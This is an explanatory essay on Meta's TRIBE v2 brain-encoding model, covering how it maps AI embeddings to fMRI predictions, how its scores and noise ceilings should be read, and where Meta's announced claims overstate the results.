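# What TRIBE v2 shows about similarity between AI model representations and the human brain

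## TRIBE v2, brain scans and what similarity can mean

TRIBE v2 is an AI model that predicts how a person's brain will respond to a video, a sound or a piece of text. Meta released it on 26 March 2026, with the trained weights, the code, a paper and an online demo, free for non-commercial use. The model takes the internal activity of three existing AI models and learns to predict brain scans from that activity. People read its success as a sign that AI resembles the brain, because nobody built those three models to imitate a brain, yet their internal activity helps to predict the brain's responses. Meta encouraged this reading. *Introducing TRIBE v2* (Meta, 2026) described a "digital twin of human neural activity". The accompanying paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), described a "striking convergence"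 between neural networks and the primate brain.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it. Part of the difficulty is that the word "similar" covers at least three different claims. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the scans record and how models are scored.

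### Scans, embeddings and scores

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, fresh blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change in oxygenation. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks about five seconds after a stimulus, so d'Ascoli and colleagues shift their recordings by five seconds to line them up with what the person was seeing or hearing.

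The signal is also coarse. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, used scans taken every two seconds, with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 3.5 by 3.5 by 3 millimetres. A block of cortex, the brain's outer sheet, that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scan gives one number for all of them. TRIBE v2 predicts one value per second at 20,484 points on the cortex and in 8,802 voxels of deeper structures. Data like these miss what neurons do within a few milliseconds, and that loss matters a good deal for claims about how the brain computes.

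To compare an AI model with the brain, researchers use the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of input inside one of its layers. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* gives a simple example. The researchers represented each word with 300 numbers, which a model called word2vec had learned by predicting each word's neighbours in large bodies of text. Nobody chose in advance what the numbers should stand for. The researchers then played stories from The Moth Radio Hour to 19 English speakers in a scanner and fitted 300 weights for each of 59,421 voxels, one weight per number. A voxel's predicted response to a word is the sum of the word's numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

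TRIBE v2 is an encoding model, which means it predicts brain activity from a stimulus, such as a film. It cannot work out from a brain scan what the person was thinking. A decoding model goes in the other direction, like Brain2Qwerty, the system in Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words*, which turns brain recordings into text.

To see how the scoring works, suppose an embedding has two numbers instead of 300, and that fitting on earlier data has given one voxel the weights 2 and 1. Here are four new moments in a recording:

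| Moment | Embedding | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation measures how well the predicted and recorded responses rise and fall together. Both columns average 1.5. Subtracting that average leaves 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −1.5 for the predictions, and 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 for the recordings. Multiplying these moment by moment and adding the products gives 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 4. The squares in each column add up to 5, so the correlation is 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8.

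The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no linear relation, and −1 for a perfectly inverted prediction. It depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it. For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues compute this correlation for each person and each brain region, using stimuli the model did not see in training. The encoding score is the average of these correlations.

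### Earlier work on predicting the brain from neural networks

The method is more than a decade old. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the highest stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. They used electrodes, not fMRI, and 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces. Their best network matched people at recognising objects, and they had never trained it on neural data. A weighted sum of its outputs predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical site, meaning the part of the variation that is not noise. That nearly doubled the best comparison model. (The figure is on a different scale from an encoding score. As a correlation it would be about 0.7.)

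The result was persuasive mainly because, among the thousands of networks that Yamins and colleagues tried, those better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.78 when the researchers searched for networks good at recognition. The network also predicted the neurons better than a hypothetical observer that knew every object's category perfectly, so it had captured something about the responses beyond the category labels.

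According to *STSBench*, later researchers found that a network's early layers best predict early visual areas and its later layers best predict later ones. But accurate prediction does not prove that a network goes through the same stages as the brain. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested one version of that inference in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, by training networks directly on fMRI from four successive visual areas. They found that networks can learn to predict these areas through representations that do not form such a hierarchy.

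For language, Alexander Huth and colleagues predicted the brain scans of people listening to stories in a 2016 paper, *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*. They used word features built from counts of which words occur together, not a neural network. In 2022, Caucheteux and King used language models instead. Their 102 participants read Dutch sentences during fMRI and during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Embeddings from a middle layer of a language model predicted the fMRI with an average correlation of 0.048.

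The score of 0.048 is very low, but it is respectable compared with the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given how noisy the recordings are. Caucheteux and King estimated this ceiling at 0.060 by predicting one reader's scan from the scans of all the other readers.

Networks that were better at predicting words also gave better predictions of the brain, though these predictions got slightly worse among the very best word predictors. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still scored 0.019, well above chance, so some of the match does not come from what a model has learned about language.

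*Making sense of transformer success* reports that these correlations surprised even the people who found them. Vision networks had a layered structure that loosely resembles the visual cortex, but nobody designed any part of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the brain's handling of language in mind. There may be a deep reason for this unplanned match, but we cannot determine what kind of match it is from the size of a correlation.

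### Three claims that share one word

The most modest claim is that the embeddings contain information that predicts brain activity, which is what an encoding score measures. Caucheteux and King define the representation behind their mapping as "linearly-readable information", meaning information that a weighted sum can extract.

A stronger claim is that embeddings and brain activity share a similar geometry. If each embedding and each pattern of brain activity is treated as a point in its own space, stimuli that lie close together in one space should also lie close together in the other. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) argue for such "common geometric patterns" in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*. The "striking convergence" in the TRIBE v2 paper is also, in its full wording, a convergence of representational geometry.

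The strongest claim is that AI and the brain compute in the same way. *Brain-AI convergence* makes this claim for language, placing the convergence "primarily at the algorithmic level". *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* moves from information to computation within two sentences of its opening. It first reports that language models' activations map linearly onto brain responses. It then notes that the mapping depends on how well the models predict words, and infers that this training goal is enough to make them "converge to brain-like computations". However, the paper goes on to list ways the models of its day fell short of people.

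A toy example shows how the information claim can hold while the geometry claim fails. An AI model gives a pair of numbers to each of four photographs: a dog by day, a dog by night, a car by day and a car by night. The animal number is 1 for a dog and 0 for a car, and the light number is 10 for day and 0 for night. The daytime dog, at (1, 10), is therefore one unit from the daytime car, at (0, 10), and ten units from the night-time dog, at (1, 0). Lighting affects the distance between photographs far more than whether they show a dog or a car.

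Suppose a brain has two voxels. One responds with 10 to a dog and 0 to a car, and the other with 1 to day and 0 to night. The daytime dog is now one unit from the night-time dog and ten from the daytime car, so its nearest neighbour is the other dog, not the car as before. Yet an encoding model can still predict both voxels perfectly, each with a correlation of 1, by putting a weight of 10 on the animal number for the first voxel and 0.1 on the light number for the second. Fitted weights can stretch one direction and shrink another without lowering the score.

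TRIBE v2 has more of this freedom than a weighted sum, because its trained mapping includes a transformer of its own. This is a sensible engineering choice. In an appendix, d'Ascoli and colleagues write that a linear relation between AI and brain representations is "known not to be true", and that AI models may combine the senses very differently from the brain. But an accurate prediction from TRIBE v2 is weaker evidence about geometry than an equally accurate prediction from a weighted sum would be. And by Caucheteux and King's definition, anything that only the transformer can extract from the embeddings does not count as represented in them.

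Networks trained in different ways can also predict real brain data about equally well. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, networks trained only on fMRI predicted areas selective for faces, bodies and words about as well as leading networks trained on visual tasks. Because many different networks can fit the same recordings, the researchers used prediction accuracy only to check that their model worked, and used other analyses to learn what the areas do.

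Two systems can also have the same geometry but compute differently. For example, two machines could multiply whole numbers from 1 to 9, one by looking up answers in a table of all 81 and the other by adding repeatedly. Both give 42 for 6 × 7 and 40 for 5 × 8, which are two units apart, and all other distances between answers are the same in both machines. Comparing answers therefore can't distinguish the machines. Timing them might, because repeated addition takes longer for 9 × 9 than for 9 × 2, while a lookup doesn't. Damaging them might also reveal the difference, because erasing one table entry makes one answer wrong, while breaking the adder makes nearly all of them wrong.

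Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, similarly argue that successful prediction shows that a language model captures dimensions relevant to human language, but that stronger claims about mechanism need behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence. Caucheteux and King point out that activity in the brain loops back on itself, while a transformer mostly passes activity forward. People also learn from a fairly small number of sentences tied to the world around them, whereas a transformer learns from enormous collections of text. These differences don't refute the computation claim outright, because, as Caucheteux and King also note, a large enough transformer might carry out computations similar to those of a looping network.

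The evidence on TRIBE v2 tests some of these claims better than others. Accuracy on recorded scans tests only the information claim. Simulated experiments, which run classic studies on the model instead of on people, test whether its predictions hold for stimuli unlike the films and podcasts it was trained on. If the model places responses to faces and places in the right parts of the brain, that counts in its favour, but the result may come from the trained mapping rather than the embeddings. Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace part of the model, can help show how much each contributes. Comparisons between AI models can provide evidence about the geometry claim, and they hint at computation if one kind of training keeps producing better predictions. Stricter controls can weaken the information claim by showing that a simple feature, such as sentence length, accounts for part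 of the score. They can also test geometry more directly by limiting how far the mapping may stretch the embeddings. The computation claim is the hardest to test with this evidence, because it requires information about timing and cause that slow scans of people watching films can hardly provide.

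## How TRIBE v2 turns AI embeddings into predicted brain activity

TRIBE v2 uses three existing Meta models as feature extractors, one each for text, sound and video. None of them was trained on brain scans, and d'Ascoli and colleagues keep them frozen, meaning their weights don't change during training. The rest of the system is the trained mapping, which learns all its weights from brain scans.

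If the researchers had also trained the extractors on the brain scans, accurate predictions might only reflect what the extractors had learned from the scans, and would be poor evidence about ordinary AI models.

To see how the parts work together, suppose TRIBE v2 processes a 100-second clip from the sitcom *Friends*, which some people in its training data watched in a scanner. Forty seconds in, a character says "coffee".

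### The frozen models

Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, receives the word "coffee" together with the 1,024 words before it in the transcript. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, so TRIBE v2 averages over the tokens in "coffee" to get one embedding for the word. This embedding also depends on the preceding words, so "coffee" gets different numbers in a scene about a first date than in a scene about a ruined shirt.

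Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0, a speech model, processes the soundtrack in 60-second chunks. It produces 50 embeddings per second, which TRIBE v2 reduces to two per second. V-JEPA 2 Giant, a video model, receives 64 frames spanning the previous four seconds. For our moment at second 40, those frames come from seconds 36 to 40.

All three streams now run at 2 Hz, or one embedding per half-second. When two words fall in the same half-second, TRIBE v2 sums their embeddings. The text stream has no words to embed when nobody speaks, so it also indicates when people are talking.

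Each extractor has dozens of layers, and every layer has its own embedding. TRIBE v2 sorts neighbouring layers into groups, averages within each group and joins the averages end to end. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as a way to keep both low-level and high-level information. But the released model uses only layers from the halfway point of each extractor upwards, according to the configuration file that Meta posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Early layers tend to be the best predictors of early visual areas, so the released model probably loses some accuracy there.

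After the grouping, each half-second of film is a list of 11,008 numbers: 6,144 for text, 2,048 for audio and 2,816 for video. These sizes come from a third-party conversion of the released weights, also on Hugging Face; the paper gives somewhat smaller sizes for text and video. None of the steps so far use brain data. D'Ascoli and colleagues spent 24 hours on 128 graphics processors computing the embeddings, then a day on one processor fitting the mapping.

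### The part fitted to brain scans

The first fitted step is a projection. For each stream, TRIBE v2 computes 384 weighted sums of the embedding, then rescales them. Joining the three streams gives 1,152 numbers per half-second, about a tenth of the input. Because the weights are fitted to brain scans, the projection can keep whatever helps to predict brain activity and drop the rest, so the geometry inside TRIBE v2 is no longer the same as in the extractors.

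The second fitted step is the transformer, which has eight layers and works on windows of 100 seconds, or 200 half-seconds. The earlier steps handle each half-second separately. For each half-second, the transformer calculates how relevant every other half-second in the window is and mixes in information accordingly. It could, for example, combine "coffee" with a face that appeared half a minute earlier. The linear baseline instead uses a weighted sum over nine seconds, with the same weights whatever the film contains. After the transformer, TRIBE v2 averages the half-seconds down to one list of 1,152 numbers per second.

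The last fitted step, the output layer, turns that list into predicted activity at each brain location. Each person in the training data has a separate set of weights in this layer, because brains differ in how strongly and exactly where they respond. Based on the paper's description, one person's output layer for the cortex has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 23.6 million.

A new person has no output layer, so d'Ascoli and colleagues added a shared one for "unseen subjects". During training, the model skips the personal layer 10% of the time and makes its prediction through the shared layer instead. The shared layer must therefore predict scans without any sign of whose they are. (The paper also describes a label for each person at the transformer's input, which would give the game away, but the released configuration switches it off.)

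Training adjusts the shared layer to reduce a quantity called the loss. For TRIBE v2, the loss is the mean squared error, which is the difference between predicted and recorded activity, squared and averaged. Suppose three people's responses at one location are 1, 2 and 6, and the model has to give the same prediction for all of them. Predicting 3 gives squared errors of 4, 1 and 9, for a total of 14. Predicting 2 gives 1, 0 and 16, for a total of 17. The average, 3, gives the lowest total of any prediction, and the same is true of the average of any set of responses. Reducing the loss therefore moves the shared layer towards the average response, which is why TRIBE v2 can predict a group's response without recordings from that group.

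According to Hugging Face's *TRIBE v2* page, the public model predicts activity for this "average" subject. Its file is about 709 megabytes, or roughly 177 million fitted numbers at four bytes each, most of them in the transformer. That is far fewer than Llama's three billion, but far more than a light adjustment would need if the embeddings already matched the brain.

During training, d'Ascoli and colleagues also use modality dropout, blanking out each of the three streams 30% of the time but always leaving at least one. All three remain only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the model usually trains with at least one stream missing, even on an ordinary film. This prepares it for podcasts and silent films and keeps it from relying too heavily on one stream.

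The other choice is the five-second shift, which pairs second 40 of our clip with the scan at second 45. The researchers fixed this delay in advance, but the transformer can still correct for slightly faster or slower responses because it also receives the neighbouring moments.

Scanner signals drift slowly over a session for reasons unrelated to the film. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that 100 seconds of context let a model use this drift to raise its score in areas that are otherwise hard to predict. They removed the drift from the recordings, which lowered the scores considerably but made them more believable.

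### Two costs of the design

V-JEPA 2 divides the picture into patches and computes an embedding for each. TRIBE v2 averages these embeddings into one, because keeping every patch would take too much memory. For example, a picture might have four patches, each with a single number for "face" that is 8 in the patch with a face and 0 in the other three. The average is 2 whether the face is at the top left or the bottom right.

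This is a serious loss for early visual cortex, where neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. A face on the left and a face on the right therefore produce activity in different places. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect their averaging to make predictions worse in these areas. If TRIBE v2 predicts early visual cortex badly, V-JEPA 2 may still have contained the right information before the averaging removed it.

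The second drawback is that the audio embeddings contain information from the future. Llama and V-JEPA 2 receive only what came before the current moment, but Wav2Vec-Bert processes each 60-second chunk as a whole, so its embedding at second 40 can depend on sounds from second 55. If a speaker says "bank" and a moment later "of the river", the embedding for "bank" may already reflect that it means a riverbank, while the viewer's brain has to guess or wait for the next words.

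d'Ascoli and colleagues mention this only for audio, but the transformer has the same property. The released configuration lets each moment draw on later moments in the window as well as earlier ones, for all three streams. The viewer's scan at second 45 cannot reflect a joke at second 90, yet the model's prediction for it can.

This is a reasonable choice for a model meant to predict scans as accurately as possible, and using future input may not help much in practice. But it limits what we can infer about computation from a good score, because the brain has to process a film as it arrives and TRIBE v2 does not.

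### Whose scans the model learned from

d'Ascoli and colleagues assembled eight existing datasets and used four for training and four for testing.

| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | What people saw or heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | *Friends* and four films |
| Lebel2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | Spoken stories from The Moth |
| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second clips without speech |
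| Wen2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Silent video clips |
| **All training data** | | **25** | **451.6** | |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Film, in a more powerful scanner |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | *The Little Prince*, read aloud |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | One of ten full-length films |
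| **All testing data** | | **695** | **666.1** | |

(The paper's text gives 167 people for the Human Connectome Project, but its table has 176, the number needed to reach the total of 720.)

Meta trained TRIBE v2 on data from 25 people, whom the configuration file lists individually. Meta's announcement gives a different impression by citing a "massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers". That wording is defensible because the project did use data from 720 people, the total in the abstract that d'Ascoli and colleagues published in March. But it is easy to misread, and The Decoder, in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images*, mistakenly reported that Meta trained the model on all 720.

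For some tests, d'Ascoli and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on new people, using up to half of each person's recordings and at most an hour. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole trained mapping in one pass through the data. To keep the new output layers small, the researchers gave each person 128 weights per brain location instead of 1,152. These fine-tuned versions learned from people in the testing datasets, but they are separate from the model that makes zero-shot predictions.

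The training datasets have a few people recorded for many hours each, about 18 on average, while the testing datasets have many people recorded for about an hour each. This split was deliberate, because earlier work had found that models learn better from long recordings of a few people, while measuring a reliable group response takes many people. The smaller training group also makes success on the testing data more impressive than the announcement implied, because predicting the average response of new people is harder after learning from 25 people than from 720.

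The "average" subject is rather narrow because the four Courtois participants supply about 60% of the training hours and are the only people in the training data who watched video with speech. Everything TRIBE v2 learned about how brains combine pictures with dialogue came from them watching *Friends*, three Hollywood films and a nature documentary.

### What changed from the first version

TRIBE v1, which won the 2025 Algonauts competition for predicting scans of people watching films, was trained only on those four people. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) used the same three extractors as v2 and a similar eight-layer transformer. Like v2, it averaged patches and used audio from the future.

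TRIBE v2 mainly adds data from 21 more people, different kinds of stimuli, and a shared layer for people outside the training data. TRIBE v1 had no such layer and was not tested on new people. The v1 competition entry combined the predictions of 1,000 separately trained models, whereas the released v2 is a single model with a narrower transformer.

The change in resolution got the most attention. TRIBE v1 predicted one value for each of 1,000 parcels, patches of cortex containing many voxels each. The competition organisers had averaged hundreds of thousands of voxels into these parcels. The recordings themselves were not especially coarse, although Meta's announcement contrasts v2 with a model trained on "low-resolution fMRI recordings". TRIBE v2 uses scans of the same four people without that averaging.

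In the May version of the paper, TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 29,286 locations (20,484 cortical points and 8,802 deeper voxels), about 29 times as many as v1. For the cortex alone, the only part of the brain that v1 covered, the increase is about twentyfold. Meta advertised a "70x resolution increase as compared to similar models". In *Meta FAIR*, heise online took this as a comparison with TRIBE v1, and The Decoder gave the figures as 70,000 voxels against 1,000.

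The source of the 70,000 figure is unclear. The March abstract gives no voxel count, and the May paper compares v2's "20k vertices" (points on the cortical surface) with v1's 1,000 parcels. The released weights produce only 20,484 values per second, all on the cortex, because Meta's code trains the model for deeper structures in a separate run.

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the value for each point on the cortex by sampling the scan within a ball of three millimetres' radius. Neighbouring points therefore share part of their signal, so a twentyfold increase in output points adds less than twenty times the detail.

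## How well the model predicts recorded brain activity

TRIBE v1 won the Algonauts 2025 contest, the TRIBE project's only result in open competition. In the v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues reprint the contest scores with a caption that credits TRIBE v2, but in the main text they attribute the win to "an earlier iteration". The contest closed in July 2025, eight months before Meta released v2.

### The Algonauts contest

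In the Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), teams received about 65 hours of scans from each of the four Courtois participants, including scans recorded while they watched the first six seasons of *Friends*. For six months, teams could test their models on season 7 as often as they liked. The organisers then released two hours of new films without the scans and allowed each team ten submissions over one week. Only results on these new films counted towards the prize.

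The new films made the contest a much better test of whether a model generalizes. A model can do well on season 7 of *Friends* partly by learning what is peculiar to the show, such as its six leads and its laughter track, but that knowledge doesn't help with a nature documentary. The cap on submissions also kept teams from tuning their models to the test. The leaderboard has since stayed open without the cap, so later scores call for more caution. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes one such entry, whose creators used the returned test scores to set its final weights.

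The organisers computed a correlation for each parcel, film and person, then averaged them. TRIBE v1 came first among 263 teams with a mean correlation of 0.2146.

| What people watched | TRIBE v1's mean score |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 (familiar series) | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* (animated) | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-partout* (children's television) | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (animated) | 0.1924 |
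| *Planet Earth* (nature documentary) | 0.1886 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.1686 |
| **Average of the six unfamiliar titles** | **0.2146** |

TRIBE v1 lost about a third of its score when it moved from *Friends* to unfamiliar films. The score of the organisers' simple linear model fell by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.09. TRIBE v1's Chaplin result is low, but impressive for a model trained mostly on a colour sitcom full of dialogue.

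The scores also depended a lot on the participant. On the Chaplin film, d'Ascoli and colleagues report 0.2249 for one participant and 0.1128 for another. The lower-scoring participant also had the lowest average for each of the top five teams, which suggests that this person's scans were harder to predict.

In *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, Scotti and Tripathy (2025) conclude that architecture hardly mattered to the contest's outcome and that the winner had the best method of ensembling, which means combining the predictions of many separately trained models. Their own team came fourth with 0.2085, using a model built entirely from linear operations. The second and third teams scored 0.2096 and 0.2094, one with transformers and the other with recurrent networks, an older design. The runner-up had a better ensemble that scored 0.2125 but missed the deadline.

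d'Ascoli and colleagues call their margin "substantial" because the gap between first and second place was larger than the gap between second and fifth. That is true (0.0050 against 0.0041), but both gaps are tiny.

A single model would have scored lower than TRIBE v1's ensemble of 1,000 models, but how much lower is hard to determine. *MultiFlow* (2026) reports a score of 0.2670 on season 7 for one newly trained TRIBE model and 0.3195 for the full ensemble. However, the single model received embeddings from ten AI models instead of the three that TRIBE was designed for, which probably lowered its score.

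The contest is therefore good evidence for the general method of fitting a mapping from pretrained embeddings to brain scans, but weak evidence that TRIBE's particular design resembles the brain, since a model with no transformer scored within 0.0061 of it.

### The highest score a model could reach

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2146 corresponds to less than 5%. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) explains that a low correlation can mean either that the predictions are poor or that the recordings are too noisy for any model to do well. The noise ceiling helps to distinguish between these explanations.

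D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated it using *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, the two training films that participants watched twice. No model could predict from the film alone how a participant's recorded brain activity would differ between the two viewings.

Suppose the repeatable part of the brain's response has variance S. Everything else in the recording, including scanner noise and stray thoughts, has variance N and is unrelated from one viewing to the next. The two recordings have only the repeatable part in common, and each has a total variance of S + N. The correlation between them is therefore

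ρ_self = S / (S + N).

A perfect model would predict the repeatable part exactly and contain no noise. Its correlation with one recording would be

S / √(S × (S + N)) = √(S / (S + N)) = √ρ_self.

This is higher than the correlation between the two recordings, because, as *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) notes, only one side of the comparison now contains noise. Averaging the two recordings would cut the noise variance in half and raise the perfect model's correlation to √(S / (S + N/2)). The first equation also tells us that N = S × (1/ρ_self − 1). Substituting this for N gives the formula that d'Ascoli and colleagues used for TRIBE v1:

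ρ_max = √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ_self)).

For example, if S is 1 and N is 3, the recordings from two viewings correlate at 0.25. A perfect model's predictions would correlate at 0.5 with one recording and at about 0.63 with the average of both.

Dividing TRIBE v1's correlation by this ceiling in each parcel gave an average of 0.54. d'Ascoli and colleagues wrote that the model therefore "captures 54% of explainable variance". This is a mistake, because 0.54 is a ratio of correlations and has to be squared to give a share of variance. Squaring it gives 0.29, so TRIBE v1 captured roughly 30% of the explainable variance. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that mix-ups between correlations and shares of variance are common in this field.

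The 30% is uncertain. The formula gives the ceiling for the average of two viewings, but participants watched most of the material only once. If d'Ascoli and colleagues scored their predictions against single viewings, the right ceiling is the lower √ρ_self, and the true share could be up to twice as large. The 30% could also be too high, because people may respond differently to a film when they already know how it ends, and Maier and colleagues show that such differences make the estimated ceiling too low.

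There are also large differences between brain areas that the average doesn't show. TRIBE v1 did best in the areas that process sound and language, where it came near the ceiling. This is a strong result because it leaves little for a better model to add in those areas. But it also makes the score less useful for comparing rival models there, since two models could reach the same ceiling in quite different ways.

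Some of the signal below the ceiling may not come from neurons. If a tense scene speeds up the viewer's heart every time, the resulting change in blood flow also repeats with each viewing. Maier and colleagues count such effects as part of the signal because a model could in principle predict them from the film.

### How slow drifts inflate a score

A model can get a high score by predicting the scanner's slow drift, without predicting any response to the film. If the real response at four moments is 1, −1, −1 and 1, and a downward drift adds 3, 1, −1 and −3, the scanner records 4, 0, −2 and −2.

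A useless model that always predicts a steady decline of 3, 1, −1, −3 would have a correlation of 0.91 with this recording. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line from the recording leaves 1, −1, −1, 1 and reduces that model's correlation to 0.

To exploit drift, a model needs some clue about how much of the session has passed. This could be the opening music of an episode or the applause at the end of a story told on stage. TRIBE v2's long window is more likely to include such clues. d'Ascoli and colleagues noticed the problem mainly in two of their training datasets, the silent clips of Wen2017 and the spoken stories of Lebel2023.

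Their remedy, detrending, usually means subtracting a fitted line, as in the example. This also removes any real response that builds steadily over a session, such as a response to mounting suspense. If the line is straight, part of any curved drift remains in the data. Detrending was still the right decision, even though it lowered the scores.

The Algonauts data did not go through this step, so drift may have slightly raised the contest scores of both TRIBE v1 and its rivals.

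Slow signals also make it harder to test whether a score is better than chance. Each scan closely resembles the one before it, so an hour of scanning contains far fewer independent observations than scans. For this test, d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore kept only one scan per minute. TRIBE v2's predictions were still better than chance across most of the cortex for people watching films with sound.

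Prediction scores were two to three times lower below the cortex than in it, though still above chance in most regions. Scanners generally pick up these deep structures less clearly, so noise probably explains part of the gap. The eight regions below the cortex include the lateral ventricles, which contain fluid and no neurons. Any above-chance score there must come from something other than local brain activity, perhaps neighbouring tissue or the pulsing of blood vessels.

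### Predicting the average response of new people

All the scores so far are for people whose scans the model had trained on. The zero-shot tests are harder because the people and stimuli in the four testing datasets were new to TRIBE v2. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the group response, the average activity of everyone who saw or heard the same thing.

TRIBE v2's best result came on data from the Human Connectome Project, in which 176 people watched film clips in an unusually powerful scanner. Its predictions had a correlation near 0.4 with the group response. This score is not comparable to TRIBE v1's 0.2146, because v1 was predicting the responses of individuals, whose scans are far noisier than a group average. The two versions also differ in resolution and in how they treat drift.

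Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so the predictions account for about 16% of the variance in the group response. d'Ascoli and colleagues also correlated each person's scan with the average of everyone else's, and the median person scored about half as high as TRIBE v2. In all four datasets, the model matched the group better than most individuals did.

The comparison favours any prediction that contains little noise, so it does not show that TRIBE v2 is more like a typical human brain than most human brains are.

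Suppose a film produces a shared response of 1, 1, −1 and −1 at four moments. Anna's scan also contains 2, −2, 2 and −2, which comes partly from scanner noise and partly from her own memories and wandering attention, so her recording is 3, −1, 1 and −3. Other people's scans contain different individual responses and noise, which mostly cancel when researchers average enough people, so the group response is close to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The correlation between Anna's recording and the group response is about 4/√(20 × 4), or 0.45.

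A model that predicts 2, 0, −1 and −1 gets the first two moments wrong, yet its correlation with the group response is 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82. This is higher than Anna's correlation because the model's predictions aren't affected by a heartbeat, head movement or unrelated thoughts. Anna's brain produced the full shared response without error, but her recording also contained other brain activity and noise from the scan, which lowered her score. Some of that other activity is part of how a brain works, and TRIBE v2 doesn't reproduce it.

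The same reasoning helps explain the Human Connectome Project scores. If the personal part of each scan has 24 times the variance of the shared response, one person's scan correlates with the shared response at 1/√25, or 0.2. A prediction that is mostly error can still reach twice that correlation. If its errors have 5.25 times the variance of the part it gets right, it correlates with the shared response at 1/√6.25, or 0.4.

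A fairer benchmark is the score a perfect model would get. Averaging the responses of 176 people shrinks the personal part from 24 to 24/176, or about 0.14. A perfect prediction would therefore have a correlation of 1/√1.14, or about 0.94, with the group response. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over brain locations that respond very differently, but a score of 0.4 still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

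In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) introduce a smaller model that predicts brain responses to speech, and they make the same point about noise. In the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, their model's predictions correlated with the group response at about 0.55, while individuals' responses correlated with the rest of the group's at only about 0.27. They explain that the second number is not a true ceiling for the first, because the model makes the same noise-free prediction for everyone.

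The Decoder correctly reported that TRIBE v2's predictions contain less noise than actual scans, which makes the model useful to researchers who want a quick estimate of an average response. The lower noise is not evidence that the model works like a brain, because an average of 100 other people's scans would also contain less noise than one person's scan, without reproducing how a brain works.

Moussa and Toneva also checked the zero-shot results independently by running the released TRIBE v2 on several spoken stories from the Narratives dataset. Its scores fell within the range that d'Ascoli and colleagues had published, so the original scores are unlikely to have depended on a quirk of Meta's own testing.

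### Adapting the model to one person

The public version of TRIBE v2 predicts only an average response, so it doesn't capture differences between individuals. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the model's predictions for all four Algonauts participants are bit-for-bit identical.

Fine-tuning the model on new individuals improved its scores in every test dataset. The fine-tuned scores were two to four times higher than those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person.

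The fine-tuned model predicts better than the linear model, but it had already learned from 451.6 hours of other people's scans, while the linear model had at most an hour of scans, too little for linear models to do well. In a similar test, Moussa and Toneva found that linear models fitted to a new listener started out worse than a zero-shot prediction and needed much more than a few minutes of scans to catch up. The two- to fourfold gain therefore shows mainly that people's brains have enough in common for one person's scans to help predict another's, which would be true whether or not AI models resembled brains.

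### Whether more data will keep helping

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on increasing amounts of the Courtois data and found that its score grew log-linearly, with no plateau. Log-linear growth means that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. If going from 10 to 20 hours per person added 0.02, then going from 20 to 40 would add another 0.02, and so would going from 40 to 80. The first gain would cost 10 hours of scanning and the last would cost 40.

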